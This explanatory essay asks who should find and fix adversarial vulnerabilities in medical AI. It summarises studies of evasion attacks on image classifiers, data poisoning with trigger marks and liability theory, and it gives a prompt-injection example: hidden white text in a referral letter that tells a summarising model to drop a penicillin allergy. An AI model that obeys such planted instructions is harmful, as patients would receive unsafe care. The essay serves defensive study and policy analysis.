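# Who should find and fix adversarial vulnerabilities in medical AI

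## The weaknesses, the parties and the tasks to be divided

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that has learned from past cases to do part of a clinician's work, such as marking a suspicious patch on a mammogram, proposing an insulin dose or condensing a long patient record into a page. In the United States, programs meant for diagnosis or treatment generally count as medical devices, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether they may be sold. *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, reports that the agency's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, with the latest decision dated 29 June. The guide counts 42 authorisations for the two decades up to 2015 and 335 for 2025 alone. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counts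 1,230 entries in radiology and 154 in cardiovascular medicine, the next largest group.

The true number is probably higher, because the FDA finds entries for its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the public summaries of its decisions. The agency warns that the list is not comprehensive. Mesko reports that no authorised device used generative AI or a large language model as of September 2026, so the list also leaves out the language models that hospitals use for letters and summaries.

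All of these systems make mistakes by chance, but they can also have adversarial vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that let a person deliberately make them fail. It is not obvious who should find and fix these weaknesses in medical AI. The company that sells the system, the company whose general model it is built on, the hospital and the regulator each have some reason to do the work and some reason to leave it to another. The attacker is to blame, but *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper on AI regulation, lists anonymous and foreign actors among those the courts can seldom reach.

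### Three ways to make a medical model fail

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that the model gives a wrong output, and using one is called evasion. For example, an attacker might target a model that examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. The attacker looks for the change that makes the model's error as large as possible without shifting any pixel by more than a small set amount. If that limit is small enough, a doctor sees the same retina in both pictures, while the model may switch from "refer to a specialist" to "no disease".

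How hard an attack is depends on the attacker's access to the model. An attacker who has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, can calculate whether to brighten or darken each pixel. One who sees only the model's outputs can submit many slightly different pictures and keep the changes that move the score, or can build a substitute model, attack that, and try the results on the real one. Either attacker still needs a way to submit the altered picture to the model.

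That last step may be the easy part. Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, regard feeding false data to a working device as the easiest kind of attack to carry out and the hardest to detect. They judged 11 of 15 authorised devices vulnerable to it. One of the 15, a retinal screening system, takes its pictures from a camera that comes with a Windows 7 computer, an old system with known security flaws. The figure of 11 needs some care because the researchers reached it by manually comparing each device with published flaws in the equipment around it and published attacks on its type of model, and for several devices they had to guess the type. This method identifies possible attacks without requiring anyone to try them on the devices.

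Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants false or altered material in the data from which the model learns. Suppose a developer collects chest X-rays from several hospitals, and someone with permission to add to one archive puts a small mark in the corner of some films that show pneumonia and labels them "normal". The model learns to recognise pneumonia from the other films, but it may also learn that the mark means "normal". If it does, it still performs well on a clean test set, but anyone who later adds the mark to a film can make the model miss pneumonia. The attacker needs access only to the training data, or to a public source from which the developer collects it, and not to the model.

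Prompt injection requires even less access. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights, outputs or training data, only a document that the model will read. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. For example, a referral letter could contain, in white type on a white background, an instruction to leave the patient's penicillin allergy out of any summary. A doctor would see an ordinary letter, but a model that summarises incoming post may follow the instruction as though the hospital had written it. Many people can send a hospital a letter.

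Attacks differ so much in the access they require that calling a system "vulnerable" means little without a threat model, which states who might attack, what they want and what access they have. A weakness that only someone with the model's weights can exploit is a different problem for a company that guards its weights than for one that has published them.

### Why there may be no faulty line to correct

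When an ordinary program has a security flaw, such as a password written into the code, a programmer can find the line, change it and check that the old attack no longer works. An adversarial vulnerability lies in what the model has learned, which is spread over a very large number of weights. No single weight is wrong, and the program may be running exactly as intended.

"Mitigation" covers both retraining the model and changing what surrounds it. The developer can retrain the model on cleaner data or on adversarial examples with their correct answers. The второй method, called adversarial training, can reduce accuracy on ordinary cases. The developer then has to establish that the new model is still fit for patients, since retraining may alter its answers on cases unrelated to the attack. Retraining usually lowers the success rate of the attacks that the developer tried, but it doesn't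 guarantee protection against others. The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and add safeguards around it, such as checking files before the model reads them or having a person confirm certain results.

Attacks are also harder to notice, and Mitra and colleagues give two reasons. Even developers find complex models difficult to interpret, so a manipulated answer does not stand out from one that is just odd. The devices also take in data from other companies' sensors, phones and networks, and an attacker may get in through any of these. The researchers cite an FBI notice that about 53 per cent of connected devices in hospitals had known critical vulnerabilities.

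An attacker might combine the two kinds of flaw by using an ordinary bug in a camera's computer to reach a learned weakness in the model behind it. If the hospital replaces the computer, it closes that route, but the learned weakness remains in the model, and an attacker who finds another way in could still exploit it.

### What each party can see and change

Five parties matter for the division of labour, and none of them sees the whole system.

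| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: the company that makes and sells the medical system | Its own training data, code and test results; the weights, if the model is its own | The model or the software around it, and the instructions for use |
| Foundation-model supplier: the company whose general-purpose model a developer builds on | The general model's weights and training data, but little of the clinical use | The general model, for many customers at once |
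| Deploying institution: the hospital, clinic or health system | Real inputs, its own network, the habits of its staff, what happens to patients | The network, who may send in files, clinical routine, whether the system runs at all |
| Regulator | What developers submit, and reports of harm | The conditions of sale, but not the model itself |
| Outside researcher | Published models and papers, and any product to which someone grants access | Nothing in the product; a researcher can report or publish |

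A developer that trained its own image classifier seems the natural party to find and fix the classifier's vulnerabilities. This is less true of a developer that builds on a foundation model, because it may rent access to the model without ever holding the weights, and the supplier may change the model without knowing that a clinic depends on it. The FDA has begun to consider this problem in a discussion paper, issued in August 2026, on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, a law firm's note, one idea in the paper is that monitoring after sale may have to include the foundation model as well as the developer's own.

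Outsiders have the least information about a device's security. Mitra and colleagues read the public summaries of authorised AI devices and found that, for over 65 per cent, the developer either gave no information on how it had assessed security risks or had used a method they considered inadequate. No summary from before 2014 mentioned such an assessment. These findings are limited evidence of neglect, because the FDA cautions that the summaries omit most of what an application may contain, so a developer may have tested thoroughly and published nothing. Hospitals choosing between products and researchers deciding where to look for vulnerabilities cannot tell from the summaries whether it did.

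### Six tasks that "responsibility" runs together

Calling a party responsible for a vulnerability can mean any of six things, and much of the disagreement comes from people meaning different ones.

The first task is adversarial testing, or red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the system fail before an attacker does. Someone must then report the results to a party that can act on them. Computer security usually handles this through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and publishes once a fix exists or an agreed time has passed. The third task is repair, which for a learned weakness requires control of the model, or at least of the software around it.

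Installing a repair is a separate task from developing it, and is easy to overlook. A corrected model protects nobody until hospitals use it. The developer can switch every customer over at once if the system runs on its own computers. If the system runs inside a scanner or on a hospital's machine, the hospital may have to take the equipment out of use and check it afterwards.

Until then, the hospital can protect patients by having a second person read the images, refusing files from outside, or switching the system off, which is itself risky if staff have come to rely on it. Developers partly determine how much of this work falls to hospitals. Mitra and colleagues describe a company whose device works with cameras from other makers. When the company learns that some of these cameras have security flaws, it can build safeguards into its device or advise users not to connect those models.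 Advising users is cheaper for the company, but every hospital then has to know about the restriction and follow it when buying cameras.

The last task is paying for the work and for any harm. Contracts settle part of this. Hospitals can use licensing agreements to make developers share the liability, as Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, advises, and can negotiate the removal of disclaimers that would shift it to users. But the injured patient is not a party to such a contract, a gap that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds in current liability regimes generally. The party that did the preventive work also need not be the one that pays. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) proposes dividing liability by two criteria, the ability to prevent harm and the resources to compensate for it, and a small developer with an excellent security team might meet only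 the first.

### Four tests for assigning a task

To assign each of these tasks, it helps to ask who has the access it requires, who has the skill, who can do it most cheaply, and who has a reason to do it. Access and skill are fairly straightforward, but often no single party has both. For example, a hospital may run a model on its own server but employ nobody who knows how to attack it, while a security researcher who knows how may have no copy of the model.

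Guido Calabresi, a law professor at Yale, gave the name "cheapest cost avoider" to the party that can reduce the cost of accidents at the least expense. In 1970 he defined it with a thought experiment in which the whole cost of an accident falls on an arbitrary person. The cheapest cost avoider is whoever that person would find it most worthwhile to pay to behave differently. Under the usual legal test of negligence, by contrast, a court must calculate whether a precaution would have cost less than the loss multiplied by its probability. If so, the defendant is at fault. Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish version of an article in the Yale Law Journal, argued that the court need not do this calculation itself, but only decide which party was in the best position to do it and act on the result. This is useful for attacks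 on medical AI because nobody knows the probability of an attack.

Calabresi and Hirschoff give the example of a $100 accident that the party who would cause it can prevent for $5 and the victim for $50. If the law leaves the loss with any victim who could have prevented it for less than $100, the other party can skip the $5 measure and wait for the victim to spend $50. The accident is still prevented, but for $45 more than necessary. A hospital that hires extra readers because a product lacks a cheap safeguard is in much the same position as this victim. Calabresi and Hirschoff also point out that a $100 safeguard that prevents ten equal accidents costs only $10 for each. This favours giving the task to whoever can make one repair serve many hospitals.

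Later writers on AI have mostly drawn that conclusion. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites several economic analyses in which developers tend to be the cheapest cost avoiders, increasingly so as systems act more independently and as developers know more about them than operators do. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) makes an exception relevant to poisoning. It argues that when a system keeps learning from its users' data, the developer of the underlying language model and the deployer of the product should be jointly liable for limiting attacks such as the injection of biased data, because each controls part of the data's route into the system.

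Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, thinks the cheapest cost avoider test is misleading. The physician at the bedside often looks like the cheapest cost avoider because they were the last person who could have stopped the error, but they have no real control over the training data or the design of the model. Segal would place liability on the party best able to observe and govern the risk across all patients. The warning about physicians is sound, but Segal builds on the older theory more than the title suggests. Calabresi and Hirschoff had already allowed that the party best placed to judge a risk may not be the one best placed to act on it, and that a court must then weigh the parties' advantages against each other.

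A party that can prevent a harm cheaply does not necessarily have an incentive to do so. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the standard economic argument that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any of them that bears none of the loss will tend to spend too little on preventing it. Hospitals know more than developers about how a system works in practice, but *Mapping AI Policy* cautions that parties at their end of the chain may lack the resources or the incentive to use what they know.

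In the example of the referral letter with the hidden line, each of the four answers could be a different party. Suppose that 200 hospitals use the same summarising product, which its developer built on a supplier's language model. Only the supplier has the access needed to retrain that model to resist hidden instructions. Outside researchers may be the most skilled at finding such tricks. The developer could well provide the cheapest remedy. It might spend $50,000 once to build a filter that removes invisible text, whereas the hospitals would spend $1 million in total if each arranged its own for $5,000. Yet the hospital has the strongest reason to act, because its patient has the allergy and its doctor will have to explain the prescription. A contract that makes the developer pay for such an injury would give it a reason to build the filter, but it would still have to learn from someone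 that the trick exists.

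## The 2019 warning in Science: act early or wait?

An early warning about models that read medical images came from outside researchers, who built such models to attack them. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) picked three kinds of diagnosis in which AI had reportedly matched doctors, trained a classifier for each, and made all three fail. They wrote for computer scientists, who at the time were more used to thinking about attacks on self-driving cars than on hospitals. A year later, most of the group joined colleagues in law and technology policy to ask in *Science* whether anyone should deal with the problem immediately or wait until medical AI had stabilized.

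### Three accurate classifiers and how they failed

The first classifier checked photographs of the retina for diabetic damage serious enough to need a specialist. The second checked chest X-rays for a collapsed lung, and the third checked close-up photographs of moles for melanoma. The researchers built all three from ResNet-50, a standard network already trained to recognise everyday objects, and trained it further on public collections of medical images. The results were close to those of the published systems the classifiers were modelled on. On a measure of how well a model ranks diseased images above healthy ones, where 1 is perfect, the retina classifier scored 0.910 and the published one 0.936, although the two were tested on different images.

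The researchers' first attack, called projected gradient descent, makes tiny changes across the whole picture by repeating one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y$ for the correct diagnosis. The loss $L$ grows as the model's answer gets worse. Its gradient, $\nabla_x L$, measures how the loss responds to each pixel, and the sign function keeps only the direction, brighter or darker, that increases the loss. The attacker moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in that direction. The operation $\Pi$ then pulls back any pixel that has moved further from the original than the set $S$ of permitted changes allows. Finlayson and colleagues ran 20 steps with a limit of 0.02 per pixel and judged the changes invisible to the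 eye.

Their second attack covers part of the image with a visible patch. They optimised the patch over the whole training set, at many positions and angles, so that the same patch would work on any image. For comparison, they also pasted in pieces of the ordinary medical images that the model had classified most confidently as the diagnosis they wanted.

They tried each attack with full access to the model, and again with only a substitute model of the same design that they had trained separately. The table shows the share of test images that each classifier got right.

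| Images given to the model | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible changes, full access | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible changes, substitute model | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch, full access | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch, substitute model | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Piece of an ordinary image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Each classifier chose between two answers, so a score of 0% is much worse than guessing and means the attacker decided the answer every time. When the attacker had full access and made invisible changes, the models were also, on average, 100% confident in their wrong answers. Ordinary patches did far less damage (last row), so covering part of the picture does not explain the failures.

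The results with a substitute model matter more in practice, because few attackers would have a company's weights. Even in these tests, the attacker knew which network design to copy. Finlayson and colleagues thought this was realistic because nearly all the successful medical classifiers published by then came from the same small set of pretrained networks, but they did not attack a commercial product. Much of the later research also assumes that attackers have extensive access. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025), which calls for mandatory robustness testing, acknowledges that it mainly simulated attackers with full knowledge of the model and that real attackers often face more constraints.

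### Motive, slow repairs and doubtful diagnoses

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues published their *Science* article, *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, in March 2019. They used billing to show that people had a motive to manipulate medical AI. American hospitals and doctors get paid by sending insurers codes for patients' diagnoses and treatment, and insurers increasingly use machine learning to flag suspicious claims. Some providers engage in "upcoding", billing for a more expensive service than the one they gave. The article put total medical fraud at $250 billion.

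Much of this behaviour is harder to classify. On its website, the Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject that combination. It recommended billing instead for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. A doctor who follows this advice submits only true codes, but chooses them for their effect on the insurer's system.

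Finlayson and colleagues expected the same contest to spread to images. Suppose an insurer will pay to remove a mole only if a classifier labels it malignant. A dishonest dermatologist might first submit a picture of someone else's melanoma. If the insurer starts checking that pictures belong to the right patient, the dermatologist might then alter the real picture invisibly. Insurers could cheat too. In the 2018 paper, the group imagined an insurer that must cover eye surgery whenever a model detects diabetic damage, and that adds noise to images of mild cases so that the model detects less of it. A doctor might even manipulate an algorithm out of kindness, by wording a record so that it approves opioids for a patient in severe pain.

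Repairs would also be slow. The 2018 paper gives the example of the International Classification of Diseases, the dictionary of diagnostic codes. As late as 2013, most American hospitals still used the ninth edition, published in 1978, although the tenth had come out in 1990. One estimate was that converting could cost a major health centre up to $20 million and take up to 15 years. This comparison is rather extreme, since a new coding system affects almost everything a hospital does, while a corrected model replaces only one program. Flaws in pacemakers and gene sequencers already on the market show the consequences of late repair more directly.

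The third part of the argument is that medicine often lacks a clear right answer. Specialists disagree about the same scan, and no one can say for certain from a photograph whether some moles are cancerous. An attacker who alters only such borderline images is fairly safe from human review, because a reviewer who disagrees with the model can't prove it was wrong. Doctors are also most likely to want a model's help with these cases.

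### The procrastination principle

Finlayson and colleagues drew on the early history of the internet rather than calling for immediate regulation. The internet's designers kept the network simple and left many problems for users to solve on the computers attached to it. Jerome Saltzer and two other computer scientists set out this approach in 1984. The *Science* article calls it the "procrastination principle", citing a 2008 book by Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor and co-author of the article. The idea is that leaving a problem unsolved until it arises often keeps a system simpler and easier to extend.

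Acting early on vulnerabilities in medical AI might give hospitals resilient systems and procedures before attackers arrive. It might also put a mistaken threat model into law, slow development, and leave systems too rigid to cope with unforeseen attacks. Waiting avoids those problems but lets vulnerable products spread through hospitals, where they are hard to replace.

Zittrain leaned towards waiting. Berkman Klein Center's *Bracing Medical AI Systems for Attacks* (2019) quotes his advice to "release and iterate as we learn" and adds that trying to prevent every possible attack could delay diagnosis for rural patients with no specialist nearby.

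Later research gives some support to the worry about writing the wrong threat model into a rule. A 2019 rule would probably have told developers to test their models against small changes to pixels, because most research then was about those. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) instead used an image generator, guided by written descriptions, to alter X-rays, and warns that a model may resist pixel changes and still fail on alterations that look medically plausible. A regulator could partly avoid this problem by requiring tests against current attacks without listing them, but somebody would then have to keep deciding which attacks are current.

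One weakness of the comparison with the internet is that the procrastination principle leaves problems to the end points, which in medicine are hospitals and clinics. Few of them could retrain a model, and by the article's own account they struggle to update their software. Waiting therefore partly means leaving the first response to problems to those least able to fix them, unless someone also arranges for developers to step in later.

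Finlayson and colleagues rejected outright one form of early action, keeping every vulnerable algorithm out of use until it was adequately resilient. They argued that delay would itself do harm, because the algorithms could improve care for millions of people. They also saw no near prospect of adequate resilience, because a defence fails if even one conceivable attack gets past it. Banning vulnerable models would in effect have kept nearly all models out of use indefinitely. The general defences available in 2019 also noticeably reduced accuracy, though later work on pathology classifiers found ways to build in robustness during development.

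### A fingerprint for every image

The paper's interim proposal is to protect the image on its way to the model, without changing the model itself. It relies on a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the contents of a file. Changing even one pixel produces a different string, so comparing hashes shows whether the file has been altered.

The camera or scanner would produce the hash when it takes the picture, and the hospital's systems would store the hash securely. The picture would then travel to the model as usual, whether the model runs in the hospital or at an insurer. An investigator who suspected tampering could calculate the hash of the file the model received and compare it with the stored one. If the two differ, the file changed after capture. To make hospitals do this, the authors suggested extending the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, the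 American rules on how laboratories handle patients' samples. They thought health care was well suited to the idea because it already works under strict procedures and inspection.

Comparing an image's hash with one recorded at capture would detect invisible changes like those in the 2018 experiments if someone made them afterward, whether that was a hospital employee or an insurer. It would also detect if someone had swapped the image for another patient's. Compressing or resizing a file changes its hash too, so investigators would need a record of legitimate processing to avoid false alarms. If they compare hashes only after a complaint, the patient may already have had the wrong treatment.

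A hash can only reveal changes made to a picture after it was taken. The 2018 paper notes this limit for the patch attack, since an eye doctor could stick the patch on the camera lens so that every picture included it from the start. A dermatologist could also tilt the camera to an angle that misleads the model, or take ten pictures and send the most useful one. Billing codes and clinical notes have the same problem, because the person who writes them can choose the wording to suit the algorithm before there is an original to hash.

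Checking image hashes would not catch a fraud that uses unaltered images. In March 2022 a federal jury convicted a Wisconsin dentist who had broken patients' teeth with a drill, X-rayed the damage and sent the images to insurers as proof that the patients needed crowns. The dentist billed more than $4.2 million for crowns between 2016 and 2019, according to *Federal Jury Finds Grafton Dentist Guilty of Healthcare Fraud and False Statements* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Wisconsin, 2022).

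Most of the work in this proposal falls to parties other than the model's developer. Equipment makers would have to add the function to their cameras and scanners, hospitals would have to store the hashes, and laboratory inspectors would have to check that they did. Hospitals would also have little incentive to comply, since they would be paying to keep evidence against their own billing departments. That is a good reason for a legal duty, or for the 2018 paper's alternative of having a third party process the raw images so that neither hospital nor insurer could tamper with them. According to the same paper, this would be difficult because five companies supplied about half of the market for electronic health records and hundreds supplied the rest, with no shared way to check that a file was intact.

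Seven years later, radiologists were still recommending much the same thing. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study in which 17 radiologists looked at a mixture of real and AI-generated X-rays. When they did not know the purpose of the study, only 41 per cent noticed anything artificial about the images made with ChatGPT. Once they knew, they correctly told real from fake 75 per cent of the time on average. The recommended safeguards include a cryptographic signature, attached when the image is taken and linked to the technologist who took it. Unlike a plain hash, the signature records who vouches for the image. The study also weakens the case for relying on human readers to catch fakes, at least when the whole image is invented.

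### The objection that nobody would bother

Many readers found the scenarios far-fetched. Matthew Lungren, then associate director of Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, told Axios in *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019) that "there are a lot of easier ways to defraud the system". He still saw an urgent need to test medical AI more rigorously before release, including tests of its protection against adversarial attacks.

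Finlayson conceded in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), which came out alongside the article, that the attacks on images were hypothetical, because he could find no insurer or regulator that used image-reading AI to approve anything. He also thought people were unlikely to use such attacks to injure patients, because few had seemed inclined to hack pacemakers even though researchers had known how for more than a decade.

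Finlayson defended the argument about billing more firmly. He defined an adversarial attack as any attempt to shape data to influence the model that processes it, whether or not it involves sophisticated mathematics. By that definition, providers were already attacking insurers' systems when they tried different combinations of codes to see which got paid. He added that hospitals spent up to $99,000 per physician per year on billing, and that some were buying software to optimise it. He also suspected that many doctors who would never submit a fake image would be comfortable rotating a real one or choosing the most favourable of several.

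The broad definition makes the threat more realistic but changes what would count as a remedy. Adversarial training does little about a doctor who picks the higher-paying of two accurate billing codes, because the dispute there is over payment rules.

Finlayson answered "Nowhere close!" when asked whether adversarial attacks were the biggest concern about machine learning in health care. He worried more about models that are used on patients unlike those in their training data, that rely on accidental features of the data, or that discriminate. He and his co-authors wrote the article because hospital and insurance executives investing heavily in AI generally had not heard of adversarial examples. He suggested that anyone evaluating a system should ask whether the people who send it data and the people who run it want different things. In many settings they do not, and effort can go to other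 problems. A hospital can ask this question without any technical skill, and doing so is more practical than holding back every model with a weakness.

Finlayson also thought these attacks matter even where no attacker is likely, because they show how badly a model can perform in the worst case and that it has not learned which differences between images are irrelevant to the diagnosis. A developer who tests for them before release therefore also learns something about how the model handles unusual images that nobody has tampered with.

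### What has happened since

One of the missing conditions has since appeared in dentistry. According to MIT News' *Taking the guesswork out of dental care with artificial intelligence*, Overjet's software, which reads dental X-rays, began as a tool to help insurers process claims, and the company was working with insurers that covered more than 75 million patients. The known frauds in this field are crude. Pearl, a competitor, says its software has found thousands of cases in which dentists reused old X-rays or other images to bill insurers, according to Becker's Dental's *How AI is being used to stop dental insurance fraud*. That is a vendor's claim about its own product, but together with the Wisconsin case it suggests that Lungren was right that there are easier ways to commit fraud.

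Billing has moved closer to what the *Science* article predicted. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers, estimated in *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs* that about $2.3 billion of hospital spending may be tied to more aggressive coding with AI. In a separate study, it put the extra cost at nearly $1 billion over two years, as reported by Niasse (2026) in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the American Hospital Association calls the accusations unsubstantiated and says that several other factors contribute to the growth in coding. The companies that make the tools blame the billing system itself, according to LaPointe (2026) in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. Both sides have money at stake, and a more expensive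 code may simply be a more complete one. Even if the insurers are right, their figures concern AI that writes claims and do not show that anyone has crafted inputs to fool a model.

As of December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of someone using adversarial examples against an AI system in clinical use. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no cutting-edge attack in health care in 2019, and recent work still relies on imagined ones. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, published in January 2026, opens with a hypothetical radiology system that misses early lung cancers after an insider tampers with its training data. The radiologists' study of fake X-rays likewise describes fraud and sabotage as risks.

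The one apparent exception is AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* (2026), an unsigned web page about an attack on chest X-ray software at an English hospital trust. It describes invisible changes to between 340 and 400 images over about six weeks. The page names neither the trust nor the software company, and no regulator or news organisation appears to have corroborated it, so it should not count as evidence that such an attack took place.

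The lack of confirmed cases is some evidence that attackers prefer other methods, but attacks may have gone unrecognized, because a hospital that kept no fingerprint of the original image would find it hard to tell an attack from an honest mistake.

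## The pathology classifiers that could be made robust while being built

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin, stained slices of tissue under a microscope. Once a laboratory has scanned the slices, a classifier can help identify a tumour's subtype. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) tested whether developers could make such classifiers harder to attack by choosing a different kind of network or training it differently.

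They compared two kinds of network. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image to pick up edges and textures, then combines these into larger shapes layer by layer. ResNet-50, which Finlayson and colleagues attacked in 2018, is a convolutional network. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and calculates how much each patch matters to the others, so it can relate distant parts of the image directly.

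### Equal accuracy, unequal resistance

One task was to sort kidney cancers into three subtypes. The team trained both networks on slides from 897 patients in a public archive and tested them on slides from 249 patients from Aachen. The other task was to tell two types of stomach cancer apart. It had less training data, from 191 patients, and was tested on data from 249 patients from Bern.

The main attack was projected gradient descent, the 2018 method, which needs the model's weights. The team let each pixel's value change by at most 0.00025 (weak), 0.00075 (medium) or 0.0015 (strong). The table shows the results on the same ranking scale as before, where guessing scores 0.5.

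| Task and network | No attack | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney, convolutional | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Kidney, convolutional, adversarially trained | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Kidney, transformer | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| Kidney, transformer, adversarially trained | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |
| Stomach, convolutional | 0.782 | 0.380 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
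| Stomach, convolutional, adversarially trained | 0.754 | 0.731 | 0.679 | 0.595 |
| Stomach, transformer, adversarially trained | 0.737 | 0.724 | 0.699 | 0.657 |

The ordinary transformer scored 0.768 on unaltered stomach slides, about level with the convolutional network, and resisted the attacks significantly better.

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues recommend transformers for pathology products, but on the kidney slides the training method made more difference than the type of network. The convolutional network scored 0.429 under the strong attack. Switching to a transformer raised the score to 0.827, while adversarial training raised the convolutional network's score to 0.932 and lowered its score on unaltered slides by only 0.006.

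The team also tried an attack that needs only the model's outputs. At the highest of the three strengths, it succeeded on 24 per cent of kidney image tiles against the ordinary convolutional network and on 3 per cent against the transformer.

The researchers examined both networks to explain the difference. The transformer responded less to small changes in the pixels, and its internal representation kept the cancer subtypes further apart. Under attack, it kept using the same regions of the image, whereas the convolutional network began to use irrelevant ones. A larger convolutional network with more pre-training did no better overall, so size alone does not explain the result.

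The transformer's advantage nearly disappeared under much stronger attacks. When each pixel could change by 0.1, the main attack succeeded on 61 per cent of tiles against the transformer and 64 per cent against the convolutional network. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues give this result little weight because they consider changes of that size to be at the threshold of human vision. But the doctor who judged the images began to notice the noise only at about 0.13 for the transformer and 0.19 for the convolutional network. Those thresholds are rough because they come from one observer and three tiles, but they suggest that an attack could defeat the transformer before anyone noticed the noise.

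Adversarial training could make the models more vulnerable to an attack that removes fine detail from the image instead of adding noise. At one setting, it raised this attack's success rate from 56 to 76 per cent against the convolutional network and from 45 to 64 per cent against the transformer.

### Why the timing matters

A developer chooses the network, its pre-trained starting weights and the training method before collecting evidence that the product works. At that stage, trying a transformer or adding adversarial training mostly takes computing time. After release, the same change produces a new model, which the developer must validate again and get to every customer, perhaps after asking the regulator's permission. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues did not estimate how much work a late change takes, but it includes all the work of an early change as well as the repeated validation and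 distribution.

Some developers had already passed that point by 2022. The researchers name two products on the market, one for breast cancer and one for colorectal cancer, and infer from public information that both probably used convolutional networks.

A hospital cannot make any of these changes because it has no training data and normally no right to alter the device, but it can ask about robustness before buying.

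### Attacks that carry over from one model to another

An attack transfers when an image altered to fool a substitute model also fools the real one. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) examines what makes attacks transfer when the attacker cannot even submit test images to the real model.

The researchers suspected that pre-training, which saves developers time and can improve accuracy, also makes models easier to attack. If the attacker and the developer start from the same public weights, their models may share weaknesses. To test this, they trained models from public weights and from scratch, using two convolutional designs. Each cell in the table below gives the score of the developer's model before and after the attack.

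| Real model and substitute | Eye photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph-node slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, both pre-trained | 0.94 → 0.00 | 0.78 → 0.31 | 0.87 → 0.61 |
| Same design, both from scratch | 0.86 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.48 | 0.87 → 0.41 |
| Different designs, both pre-trained | 0.94 → 0.24 | 0.78 → 0.50 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Different designs, both from scratch | 0.86 → 0.55 | 0.75 → 0.64 | 0.87 → 0.71 |

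Shared pre-training helped the attacker most on eye photographs, where it had also improved accuracy most. On the lymph-node slides, it did not improve accuracy and made attacks less effective. The danger came from giving both models the same starting point, since the score fell no lower than 0.80 when only the real eye model was pre-trained and the substitute was trained from scratch.

An attack also did more damage when the substitute model had learned from the same images as its target. It reduced the from-scratch eye model's score to 0.44, compared with 0.56 when the substitute had learned from a different set of the same size. Earlier medical studies, including the 2018 one, gave the attacker the same data as the developer, so they may overstate the danger to a product trained on private images.

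Bortsova and colleagues advise developers to ask whether users have a motive to manipulate the system and could do so undetected. If so, developers should add defences, rely less on standard networks and public data, and keep design details private, while still publishing how they evaluated the product. However, avoiding pre-training can make a model too inaccurate for most clinics to want. With a tenth of the data, an eye model trained from scratch was almost immune to the attack, but it scored only 0.61 on unaltered photographs, against 0.88 for the pre-trained version.

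### Whether the transformer's advantage has lasted

Part of the advantage may have come from how people train transformers. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) describes a controlled comparison from 2021 in which Bai and colleagues trained a convolutional network with the routine normally used for transformers. The network then resisted attacks as well as transformers did. Transformers still did better on unattacked images that differed from the training data. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues had checked the effects of size and pre-training but had not isolated the effect of the training routine.

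Evidence from other medical images is also mixed. In *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models* (2025), a transformer was the most accurate classifier of skin disease on clean images but did worse than two convolutional networks under attack. Adversarial training raised the transformer's accuracy on attacked images from 27.6 to 90.0 per cent. *A Verifiable Framework for Brain Tumor Classification* sensibly concludes that developers have to measure each model's robustness and cannot infer it from the type of network.

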